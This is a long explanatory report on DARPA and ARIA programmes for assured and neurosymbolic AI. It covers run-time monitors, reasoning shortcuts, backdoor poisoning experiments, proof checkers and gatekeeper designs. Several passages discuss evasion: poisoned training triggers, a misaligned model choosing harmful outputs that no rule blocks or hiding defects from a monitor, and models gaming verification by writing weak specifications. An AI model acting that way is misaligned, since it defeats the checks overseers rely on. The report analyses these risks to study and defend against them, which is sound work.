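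The programme also studied sabotage, in which an attacker poisons a classifier's training data so that the classifier behaves normally until a trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in its input. One team built a tool for finding such triggers, and according to Turek's slides, a person using it did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. The attack also worked without the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit the weakness.

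Explainable AI succeeded as research. It replaced a vague demand for transparency with evidence about when explanations help and how to test them. It did not find a universal method, and Gunning and colleagues concede that even a computational model of how people understand explanations was "a bridge too far". The programme also produced a public toolkit of code and papers. The toolkit and the work with GE Healthcare could lead to practical use, but neither is evidence that a hospital or military unit adopted the techniques.

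### Monitors for machines that learn

The Assured Autonomy programme dealt with vehicles that contain neural networks. Engineers normally certify a vehicle before it enters service, on the assumption that it won't change afterwards. A component that keeps learning breaks that assumption. The programme therefore sought ways for engineers to establish safety provisionally at the design stage and keep checking it while the vehicle operates. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls this continual assurance.

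A Boeing system for taxiing aircraft shows how this works. A neural network uses camera images to estimate where the plane is on the runway. Separate software, called a run-time monitor, checks whether the system stays within limits engineers set in advance. If it doesn't, the monitor hands control to a simpler system, which might just stop the plane. In a demonstration described on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a team simulated a defect in the neural network, and the monitors intervened and kept the plane safe.

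The team also built an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. For example, the claim that a plane will stay on the runway might depend on the claims that the monitor will detect a bad position estimate and that the brakes will then stop the plane in time. Engineers can test or prove each of these separately, which is much easier than proving something about the whole network.

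The first phase lasted 18 months and covered air, land and sea. ExecutiveBiz reports that Boeing's test platforms included a flight simulator and a real aircraft. Another group demonstrated its tools on an autonomous army vehicle, and a third worked on an underwater vehicle that would monitor its own condition and choose safe actions. Sandeep Neema, the programme's manager, said important work remained before the technology could be used in the real world.

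DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals for its next programme, credits Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitors and a framework for assurance cases. But DARPA also saw limits to this approach. Even when a defect in a network is found, retraining, the usual remedy, may not remove it. And a monitor that repeatedly interrupts an unreliable network keeps the vehicle safe but compromises its mission.

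If a mission requires 100 decisions and the monitor has an independent 2% chance of having to take over on each, only about 13% of missions will finish without an interruption. That interruption rate may be acceptable for a plane that can stop on a runway and wait for help, but not for a drone that has to complete a flight over hostile territory.

Assured Autonomy still has the best claim of the four programmes to have produced something an engineer could use. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* mentions a toolbox released to researchers and a planned release through a Defense Department platform. Darren Cofer, who worked on the taxiing project, and colleagues published a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance, which *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites. A flight test is far from routine service,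 though, and DARPA has struggled to get the armed forces to adopt even its tools for ordinary software. An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, used formal verification to protect drone software from hackers, but Albon (2025), in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, reports that the agency was still pushing for wider military adoption of its resilient software tools.

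### Logic for a drone over a city

ANSR was DARPA's attempt to make the learned component itself more reliable. It aimed to train a network together with symbols, such as rules, equations or small programs, so that each could correct the other. DARPA said early results gave it some confidence. In one, a system learned its driving policy as a short program that people could read and verify, and it avoided crashes in an environment it had not seen. In another, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects in a scene were positioned, in several cases raising accuracy by 30–40% over the baseline.

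DARPA defines a trustworthy system as one that withstands natural and hostile changes to its inputs, comes with evidence about its safety and risks, and behaves predictably relative to a specification. The definition is demanding, but it doesn't require the system to have good aims, so a missile that reliably hits the target its operator selected could satisfy it.

The test task is surveillance of a crowded city. A person picks an area, and an autonomous aircraft has to explore it, avoid collisions, distinguish enemies from civilians and build up a map of threats and safe routes. The aircraft would also carry a payload for what the military calls "effects", and a human would supervise the payload's use.

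DARPA divided the work into three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. In the first, teams test parts of the task in simulation and assume that the other parts work. For example, they test the aircraft's decisions about where to fly while assuming that it sees everything perfectly, and its understanding of the scene while a person guides the flying. The second phase combines the parts, and the third ends with a live exercise. Success in the first phase would therefore be weak evidence that the complete system works, because a good flight planner may do badly when it relies on imperfect vision.

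DARPA set ambitious targets of a tenfold improvement over existing systems and a performance loss below 5% when an adversarial testing team changed the scene, for instance by altering how people and vehicles moved. It projected that the best existing systems would recognise 60% of objects, so the tenfold improvement can't be in accuracy. If it means a tenfold cut in errors, accuracy would have to rise to 96%.

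DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names teams including the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, Collins Aerospace and the research institute SRI International. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory would test their work independently. The call for proposals had assumed a start in January 2023, and so an end to the live-exercise phase in January 2027, but DARPA didn't announce the teams until September 2023. Neither that announcement nor SRI's project page reports scores against the two targets, so the targets are best treated as hopes.

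SRI's project also departs less from mainstream AI than the programme's aims suggest. According to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, its system, TrinityNS, combines logic programming with foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind products such as chatbots. TrinityNS may therefore inherit flaws from the foundation model's training, unless the logic catches them.

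### CLARA and the trouble with tacking on

CLARA is meant to replace the "tack-on" approach, in which, for example, a language model sends a sum to a calculator. The calculator will get the sum right, but nothing guarantees that the model sent it the right sum or will use the answer properly.

In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the programme's manager, Grosof (2026), gives DeepProbLog as an example of a deeper combination. It trains neural networks and logical rules together, so the logic shapes what the network learns instead of checking it afterwards. In a standard exercise, the system is given pictures of two handwritten digits and their sum, but not the digits themselves. If the sum is 8, the rule of addition identifies the pairs that would produce it, such as 3 and 5, and training makes the network more likely to read the pictures as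 one of those pairs. After many examples, the network learns to read individual digits, even though nobody has labelled them.

The network can still misread a 3 as an 8, and the logic will then derive a wrong total through valid steps. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns against this problem, in which later stages of a system treat uncertain predictions as facts.

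CLARA has two technical areas. Teams in the first develop new combinations of learning and reasoning, while those in the second build a software library that makes the combinations work together. No organisation can receive money for both. The main targets for the first area are:

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Types of AI tightly combined | At least two | At least three |
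| Proof | Automatic proofs of the system's outputs | Same |
| Errors | No more than the best existing system | Same |
| Computing time | Grows manageably with problem size when the system is in use | Also grows manageably during training |
| Training data | No target | Less than existing systems need |

The computing target is hard to meet because exact reasoning about uncertainty quickly becomes impossible as the number of facts grows. If a system has to consider 600 yes-or-no facts that might all affect each other, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with more than 180 digits. Grosof's slides show that if the facts fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, numbers.

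This approach works only if the groups are independent. If fog affects many of a drone's sensors at once, a system that treats them as independent will badly underestimate the chance that they all fail together. Advocates of N-version programming made the same mistake. One prospective bidder asked what would happen if nobody knew the right structure in advance, and DARPA replied that learning it was one of the programme's challenges.

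There is still little evidence that CLARA can meet its targets. Grosof cites a 2015 pilot he helped develop, which used logical rules to check compliance with a US banking regulation. The pilot was about 1,000 times faster than the existing process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. But the existing process was essentially manual, and a banking regulation is already a set of written rules. The pilot is good evidence for automated reasoning in that kind of setting, but it does little to show whether the same assurance can extend to neural networks.

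In CLARA, DARPA also seems to make less use of Explainable AI's main lesson than it could. It promises explanations that people can understand, but when a bidder asked whether teams should plan studies with human participants to test this, DARPA said it did not expect them to. The programme's independent evaluators may run such studies. If they don't, the programme could produce logically correct proofs that operators don't understand.

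DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) caps each award at $2 million over the two phases, including any computing the team must buy. Teams should release their software and algorithms as open source, and they may use language models as components. In an amendment to the call, DARPA (2026) set 16 June as the target date for awards and 22 June as the expected start. The programme page lists no winners. On that timetable the first phase would run until September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether CLARA's approach works.

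### Small awards, narrow systems

These sums are small by AI industry standards. According to West Point, one ANSR team that includes SRI received $6.4 million over four years, of which West Point researchers got $1 million. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Receives $2.8M DARPA Grant to Demonstrate New AI Model* (2024) reports another award, of $2.8 million over three years. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in one early round, enough to pay for 550 CLARA awards of the maximum size.

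The gap with frontier models matters less for DARPA's own purposes than it seems. A drone that maps a city doesn't need to write poetry or prove theorems, and the military often lacks the data and computing power that large models require. A few million dollars can pay for a useful monitor or a better way of combining rules with a neural network, but not for a replacement for a frontier model. So if these programmes are a hedge against misalignment, it must be because they produce checks on frontier models.

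The threats DARPA describes are machines that fail in unfamiliar conditions and enemies who attack those machines. It didn't design its explainable and assured AI programmes to address misalignment, in which machines pursue aims of their own. Gunning and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the AI apocalypse had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". Few people who now worry about misalignment would agree, but the remark fairly reflects the purpose of the Explainable AI programme.

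Some of the work could still be useful against misalignment. If a plane is leaving the runway, a run-time monitor will react the same way whether the cause is a software defect, a poisoned network or a system deliberately trying to crash. Engineers write the monitor's limits by hand, so it need not inherit faults from the network's training. A second network from another developer would offer less of this protection, because it would probably have learned from similar data.

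On a runway, engineers can specify where the plane must not go, measure where it is and stop it safely. They have no comparable boundary for an agent that writes software, gives advice or does research, where a harmful action can look much like a helpful one. The taxiing demonstration also didn't test the monitor against a system that hides its defects, as a misaligned agent might.

Making a system's rules explicit doesn't settle what the rules should be. One of Grosof's slides suggests that a targeting system could have a built-in rule against attacking anything too close to a school bus. A bidder asked how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before the system could accept a school bus inside an attack area. DARPA answered that systems should report probabilities along with information about how reliable those probabilities are. That would help a commander decide,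 but someone still has to choose how high the probability must be, and a system can prove that it followed that threshold even if the threshold is a bad one.

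## Do neurosymbolic systems inherit the failures of their neural parts?

Neurosymbolic systems inherit many of their networks' failures, because their logic works only with the symbols a network supplies. Explicit rules can block answers that break them, and a proof checker can reject an invalid proof however unreliable its source. But a network's output can satisfy every rule and still misdescribe the world, and a valid proof can be of the wrong statement. DARPA is funding its ANSR and CLARA programmes in the hope that logic will make learned systems trustworthy. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) notes that such claims are common but rarely tested thoroughly.

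### Four ways to join the parts

The most direct design has a network turn raw input, such as a camera image, into symbols, from which a reasoner draws conclusions. DeepProbLog, which learns to read handwritten digits from their sums, works this way. The network gives every possible set of symbols c a probability, given the image x. The reasoner then adds up the probabilities of all the sets that lead to an answer y:

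P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), over every c from which the rules derive y

If no set of symbols leads to an answer, its probability is zero and the system can't give it.

Other developers use the rules only in training, as a penalty, and the trained network runs without them. One such penalty, the semantic loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to permitted combinations of symbols. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a network whose penalty has fallen to zero by the end of training may break the rules on new inputs.

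Without changing the learned controller, a shield blocks any action that the rules forbid, much like the run-time monitor on Boeing's taxiing system. It needs information about the current situation to apply those rules. If it relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians, it will let the car drive on whenever the network misses one.

Finally, a language model can write a program or a mathematical proof for a separate program to check.

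| Design | Errors the symbolic part can catch | Errors that pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Network feeding a reasoner | Answers that no reading of the input could produce | A wrong reading that leads to a permitted answer |
| Rules built into training | Broken rules on the training examples | Any error after training, including broken rules |
| Shield around a controller | Actions the rules forbid in the situation the shield detects | Wrong information about the situation, and harmful actions that no rule covers |
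| Language model with a proof checker | Invalid proofs | A valid proof of something the user didn't want |

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A neurosymbolic system can give the right answers, obey all its rules and still attach the wrong meanings to its symbols. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Suppose DeepProbLog learns from just two examples: pictures of a 4 and a 5, labelled 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2, labelled 5. Marconato and colleagues show that the network could learn to read the digits like this:

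| Picture | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the first sum is 3 + 6 and the second is 1 + 4, so both answers are right and training has nothing left to correct. But if someone then shows the system a 4 and a 2, it will read them as 3 and 4, add those correctly, and answer 7.

More examples can help. Two pictures of a 5, labelled 10, would force the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. A 5 and a 3, labelled 8, would do the same for the other two digits. Marconato and colleagues also suggest training the system to give the product as well as the sum. In this small example, a network that swapped 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 would still get both sums and both products right, so their claim that only the correct reading would remain isn't quite true here.

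For some rules, no amount of data can ensure that a network learns the intended meanings. If the task is to say whether two binary digits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will always answer correctly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind and works out when a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. A designer can therefore look for shortcuts before training.

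The standard example of the danger is a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop every time it should. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when there are people in the road. Even in the original car, the explanations would be wrong, because the car would report a red light each time it stopped for a pedestrian. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not rule out this failure, because the proof would apply only to whatever the network labels "pedestrian".

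Rules can also be too easy to satisfy. For example, a network that never detects a pedestrian always satisfies "if there is a pedestrian, stop". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of shortcut that is a particular problem when the rules provide most of the training signal.

Reasoning shortcuts are closely related to reward hacking. In both, training rewards a result that developers can measure, and the system reaches it in a way they didn't intend. Adding logic changes where this happens but doesn't remove the cause. Several neurosymbolic architectures could also share the flaw. Marconato and colleagues explain that, for a given task, all the architectures they cover allow the same deterministic shortcuts, meaning those that misread a symbol the same way every time. The rules and the data create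 these shortcuts, so a funder can't remove them by backing a different way of combining logic with a network. Two systems might still learn different shortcuts from the same set.

### How bad the problem gets

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured how well systems predict both the final answer and the symbols used to reach it. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system finds most instances of a category with few false alarms. When DeepProbLog learned from pairs of digits that were both even or both odd, it scored 0.94 on the sums but 0.06 on the digits. The researchers chose tasks that allow shortcuts, so this result shows how bad the problem can get, not how common it is in practice.

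They also tested the ambulance problem in simulated traffic scenes:

| System | F1 score, usual rules | F1 score, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on fuzzy logic | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Neural network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The plain network scored highest under the usual rules and dropped the most when they changed, so explicit rules helped somewhat even in systems with badly confused symbols. But the best score under the ambulance rules came from a network without explicit rules that used CLIP, a model already trained on a huge number of captioned images. In this test, broad training on ordinary data helped a system handle new conditions more than logic did.

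The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves, for instance by telling the network which images contain pedestrians. Labels are expensive, so *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses very few. Its network compares each new image with a prototype of each concept, built from labelled examples. With a single labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's score for recognising digits rose from 0.04 to 0.96. On a puzzle about coloured shapes, its concept score rose from 0.25 to 0.94.

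Real driving images were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 of them for 21 concepts, and the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, a gain smaller than the reported spread of about 0.15. The problem also returned when some concepts had no labelled examples. In the shapes puzzle, leaving out one concept cut the score from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving out two cut it to 0.42, so the designer has to know in advance which concepts will matter. According to Marconato and colleagues, researchers have tried four kinds of remedy on the real driving images, and none prevented every shortcut.

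If developers can't remove the shortcuts, they may still be able to find them. A method called bears trains several networks that all give the right answers, and pushes them to interpret the symbols differently. If all of them recognise the same green lights, the rules and data have probably fixed what "green light" means. If they disagree about pedestrians, the system should be less confident about pedestrians, and people know which images to label. The method works because the networks can make different mistakes. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, so this use of diversity takes few resources.

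### Attacks that logic stops

An attacker who poisons the training data can choose which error the system makes. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) added a trigger, such as a small patch or a slight warping, and a false answer to a tenth of the training images. They then compared DeepProbLog with a plain network that read images in the same way but had no rules. One task was to multiply a handwritten digit by a known number from 0 to 9, and another was to choose a car's actions. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer across different types of trigger, excluding one type that failed against both systems on arithmetic.

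| Attacker's target | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| Product of 13 | 60–89% | 0% |
| Product of 0 | 93–100% | 91–100% |
| Car goes forward and stops at once | 42–100% | 0% |
| Car goes forward | 51–98% | 59–97% |

DeepProbLog couldn't output 13, however its network classified the digits, because no two digits multiply to 13. But the attacker only needed the network to classify the marked digit as 0 to make the system output 0, because any number times 0 is 0.

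Corallo and colleagues turn this into a limit that a defender can calculate before training. If the trigger always causes the same misreading z, the attack can't succeed more often than

R(t) = the largest value, over all z, of P(the rules turn z and the known number into t)

where t is the attacker's target. For example, if the task is addition and the target is 9, any misreading gives 9 with only one of the ten known numbers, so the limit is about 10%. The three working attacks all came very close to it.

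The zeros in the table are less reassuring than they look. An attacker who wants to cause a crash needs the car to go forward at the wrong moment, not to go forward and stop at the same time, and the rules did almost nothing to prevent the car from wrongly going forward. A zero also means only that the system didn't give the attacker's chosen answer, so it may have given another wrong one.

When an attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a specific one, the rules usually gave little protection. On addition, one trigger succeeded 86% of the time against DeepProbLog and 56% against the plain network. If the picture shows a 5, the known number is 8, and the trigger makes the network misread the 5 as a 7, the system answers 15 instead of 13 without breaking any rule of arithmetic. The rules also didn't stop the network from learning the trigger. The network's internal representation of the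 marked images was already distinct when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

These experiments cover poisoned training data. Rules can also help against images that an attacker alters after training, and Corallo and colleagues cite a traffic-sign system that uses rules this way. But the system's designers wrote the rules as a defence for that task, so the example doesn't show that neurosymbolic systems are robust in general.

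### What a proof checker can guarantee

The best case for hybrids comes from formal proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes language models as tireless but fallible sources of candidate proofs. A separate checker rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow. As long as the checker never accepts an invalid proof, the system as a whole won't either, even if the model is wrong 99 times out of 100.

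This is a much stronger guarantee than a second neural network could give, because it doesn't depend on the two systems making different mistakes. It also holds if a misaligned model deliberately includes a false step, since the checker's result depends only on the proof. People still have to trust the checker, but that is much easier than trusting a language model.

The proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why a verifier can't tell whether a specification describes what the user wants. In another of its examples, the user wants a program to remove the first item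 in a list, but the specification describes removing the last.

The benchmark includes 182 cases in which someone deliberately damaged either a plain-English request or the matching specification. The code passed verification in all 182 because the benchmark required it to, so the figure doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen. The cases do show that code can pass verification even when the specification doesn't match the request.

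Specifications were hard to get right long before language models wrote them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its specifications many times to match the intended behaviour. A language model may now write the specification, the program and the proof, as *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes. If the proof fails, it can be hard to tell which of the three is at fault, according to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). If the proof succeeds, an error may go unnoticed.

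*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) tested how well Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, unaided, could add formal checks to correct programs. The model scored 0.89 for valid syntax and 0.63 for checks that held when the program ran correctly, but only 0.26 for completeness, which measures whether the checks can expose faulty versions. Qwen2.5-Coder is an old model, and the strongest current ones should do much better. Weak checks are still the most worrying errors, because they pass unnoticed, while checks that are too strict fail visibly.

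Training could make this worse. If developers reward a model for verified code and also let it write the specification, the easiest way to earn the reward is to specify very little. The checker would then be an imperfect grader like any other, even though it checks every proof correctly.

Another language model can review the specification. Amster and colleagues had one model translate it into plain English without seeing the user's request, so that the request couldn't influence the translation. A second model then compared the translation with the request. This method caught about 94% of the bad specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and about 88% for mathematical statements in Lean. Both models were versions of Claude, and neither was the most capable available, so better models might catch more. But the errors were mostly simple edits that the researchers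 had planted. If one language model misunderstands a request, a related model may misunderstand it in the same way.

Running a specification on concrete examples is a more independent test. Giving the sorting specification the input 3, 1, 2 and an empty output would expose the problem. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark on which such tests caught errors that a language-model judge missed.

A proof about a machine that acts in the physical world also depends on a model of that world. For example, a proof might show that a car travelling at 72 km/h will stop within 30 metres, assuming a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7. The car needs about 29 metres to brake on that road, but about 204 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. The proof remains valid on ice, but its assumption about the road is false, and the checker cannot detect this.

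### A better system can be a poor hedge

Logic can eliminate invalid proofs and answers that break a correctly stated rule, as long as the rules still apply when the system is in use. Some other failures change form, and the usual tests may no longer find them. For example, an error in the answer becomes an error in the meaning of a symbol, or a bug in a program becomes a gap in its specification. Logic mostly doesn't fix poisoned data or misreadings that lead to permitted answers. It mostly doesn't fix wrong aims either, since a proof about a program doesn't cover the model that wrote it.

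Even a large improvement in reliability may therefore add little diversity. Suppose a language model gives a bad output on 10 of every 100 tasks, and a set of rules would block four of those outputs. A hybrid built from that model and those rules fails on only six tasks, but the original model fails on all six too. A second developer's ordinary model that also failed on 10 tasks would be a better backup for the original if the two failed together on fewer than six.

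A misaligned model could make the comparison worse for the hybrid. The rules block 40% of ordinary mistakes, but a model trying to cause harm could choose outputs that no rule forbids, such as "forward" instead of "forward and stop". The symbolic part offers more protection when it doesn't rely on the network to perceive the world or decide what to check, so a shield with its own position sensor and limits written by engineers protects better than a specification that a language model writes for itself.

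## Why did the UK's ARIA drop its plan for specialised safe AI?

ARIA dropped the plan because mainstream models were improving so fast that it expected them to supply the same skills without its help. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that people could use powerful AI through systems whose safety had been mathematically checked by computer. The programme now builds tools that help ordinary models write proofs, and its first target is software security.

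### How the gatekeeper would work

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, began with a complaint about safety testing. Developers try a model on a finite set of prompts and release it if it rarely misbehaves. Users then write prompts that nobody tested and connect the model to software that the testers never saw. ARIA wanted a guarantee that covers untested situations too:

P(harm | C) ≤ p, for every plausible starting condition C

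*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) named this general approach. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. ARIA's version was a "gatekeeper" that would let another AI system act only if that system came with such a proof.

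ARIA always planned to build the gatekeeper from mainstream models rather than a new architecture. It would fine-tune copies for different jobs, such as helping experts write the world model, searching for proofs and controlling equipment. The plan changed how people would use AI and part of how they would train it, but kept most of the usual training data. To protect against the models' flaws, ARIA would rely on the proof checker, which is not trained on data, and on people reviewing the world model and the specification.

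### Balancing a power grid

One of ARIA's suggested uses was balancing an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand constantly. In a simplified version, engineers and an AI assistant first write equations for the power stations, lines and batteries. They attach probabilities to things they can forecast, such as tomorrow's demand. Where the probabilities are unknown, they give a range, and the guarantee has to hold across all of it.

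They then write the specification. An example in ARIA's plan counts only harm that the AI causes, and sets the limit at one in 10,000:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would not have been if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Under this rule, the AI isn't responsible for a power cut that a storm would have caused anyway. But an AI that did nothing while a blackout developed would also satisfy the rule, so the operator needs a second specification for how well the AI does its job.

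Next, one AI system trains the controller and another looks for a proof. One kind of proof gives every state of the grid a danger score, V. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in any blackout, and while the controller is running its expected value never rises from one moment to the next. It follows that:

P(a blackout ever happens) ≤ V(starting state)

If the score starts at 0.00005, the chance of a blackout is at most one in 20,000, which meets the specification if blackouts are the only harm. Suppose the grid's current state has a score of 0.01, and the controller's next action has a 10% chance of raising it to 0.05 and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.005. The expected score is 0.0095, which is below 0.01, so that state passes. Finding a score that works for a whole grid is very hard, but checking one is easier because the checker looks only one step ahead from each state instead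 of following every possible future.

A second safeguard could work while the grid is running. Before each action, software checks that a simpler backup controller could still bring the grid to safety afterwards. If the main controller tries to empty a battery while prices are high, but the grid would need that battery if a power station failed, the check fails and the backup takes over. The backup also takes over if the check runs out of time. Boeing's taxiing system for DARPA used a similar switch. Other software compares sensor readings with the world model, because the proof applies only while the real grid behaves like the model's equations.

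### Three doubts about the plan

ARIA divided the £59 million programme into three technical areas, and gave each one a common objection to answer:

| Area in 2024 | Objection | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
| Machine learning: AI that writes models, finds proofs and trains controllers | AI with proofs could not compete with AI without them | Cancelled it before the main award |
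| Applications: trials in areas such as energy and supply chains | Nobody would use it when mainstream AI was available | Let the first projects finish, then switched the focus to cybersecurity |

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have mostly questioned whether its proofs would hold in the real world. Andrew Dickson argued on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that a proof covers only a mathematical model, and that the AI threats people fear most involve systems, such as the human body, that are too complex to model or measure well enough. He also doubted that AI would improve such models in time. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online survey of safety research, notes that the approach depends on finding the right concepts for describing the world, though not on getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

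ARIA's plan partly avoided the need to describe the whole world by having experts describe one application at a time in a shared mathematical language. ARIA also looked for applications that scientists already understood and could predict, where the main difficulty was the number of components. This approach suits a power grid, but it doesn't help much with an AI system that gives advice or does research, because the system's effects depend on what people come to believe and do, and nobody has a reliable model of that.

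The objection about adoption was at least as serious, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems placed behind it. ARIA hoped for an international agreement to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until the world had defences against rogue AI. In ARIA's simplified model of the incentives, the agreement could hold if those defences took less than 15 years to develop and the checked systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Those figures came from ARIA's assumptions, and governments had not made any such agreement.

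### The competition ARIA stopped

ARIA meant the machine-learning money for a single new institution. In April 2025 it offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to each write a full proposal over three and a half months. It warned them that it might not fund any of the proposals.

One of the teams was Conjecture, a London company that had proposed an approach called cognitive emulation in 2023. The idea was to build AI that reasons in human-like steps, so that people could follow the reasoning and predict what the system could not do. Conjecture saw the alternative as giving a whole task to one large model and trusting whatever happened inside. A cognitive emulation can still use language models for individual steps, so it differs from mainstream systems mostly in how developers combine and supervise those steps.

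The main call opened in June 2025, with £18 million for one winner. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and wanted a British non-profit with very strong security, a board devoted to the public interest and at least £3.6 million from other funders. The terms were strict because the research, if it worked, could produce an AI system that reliably meets any specification, including a harmful one.

ARIA stopped the competition close to the 1 October application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple says that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, since many of the abilities it would develop should soon be available anyway. Dalrymple told colleagues that the competition would probably end without a winner. ARIA's chief technology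 officer asked why they didn't stop it immediately, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

So far the forecast about proofs looks right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Dei Vilkinsons, whose start-up HASH works on the programme, wrote in May 2026 that specially tuned models no longer seemed necessary for using the programme's mathematical tools.

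But writing proofs about software was only part of the cancelled work. The team would also have built world models and trained controllers that a verifier could check. ARIA said in 2026 that it may not be possible to prove in the ordinary way that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and suggested training a second network to find something like the danger score. Claude's results provide little evidence about how soon a mainstream model could do all this for a real grid.

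### From power grids to software

Nora Ammann took over as programme director and published a new thesis in May 2026. It moved the £18 million to tools for AI agents that write and check proofs together, including a database that can reject new entries that lack a valid proof. According to the thesis, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society harder to attack.

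ARIA gives a related reason for dropping its planned second round of projects in areas such as energy. The original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Once they did, a safe way of using powerful AI could no longer protect anyone from people who chose to use it unsafely.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) argues that cybersecurity was the most urgent alternative. AI models had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including one that had survived for 27 years in a carefully audited operating system. Finding and fixing bugs one at a time helps, but attackers can use the same models to find bugs and exploit them before a hospital or a power company installs the fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids,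 water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires.

ARIA's main precedent is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its engineers rebuilt the software of vehicles, including a helicopter, around formally verified components. One component, the operating-system core seL4, keeps programs apart so that an attacker who takes over one can't reach the others. In one test, attackers started with control of the helicopter's camera software and still couldn't get into its flight controls. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive after the change of course, had led the programme at DARPA, so ARIA isn't a neutral judge of it. But the attackers' failure is strong evidence that verification can work outside a laboratory.

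Few engineers have copied HACMS because verifying software takes so much labour. According to Ammann, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. AI could reduce this labour. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark on which off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% in two others.

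ARIA opened its cybersecurity call in May 2026 and has since committed £22 million to eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams in this part of the programme work in eight-week sprints, and a separate ARIA partner attacks what they build. This is a better test than a demonstration designed by the developers, as DARPA's land vehicle project showed in the 1980s. ARIA has not yet announced any results from the projects.

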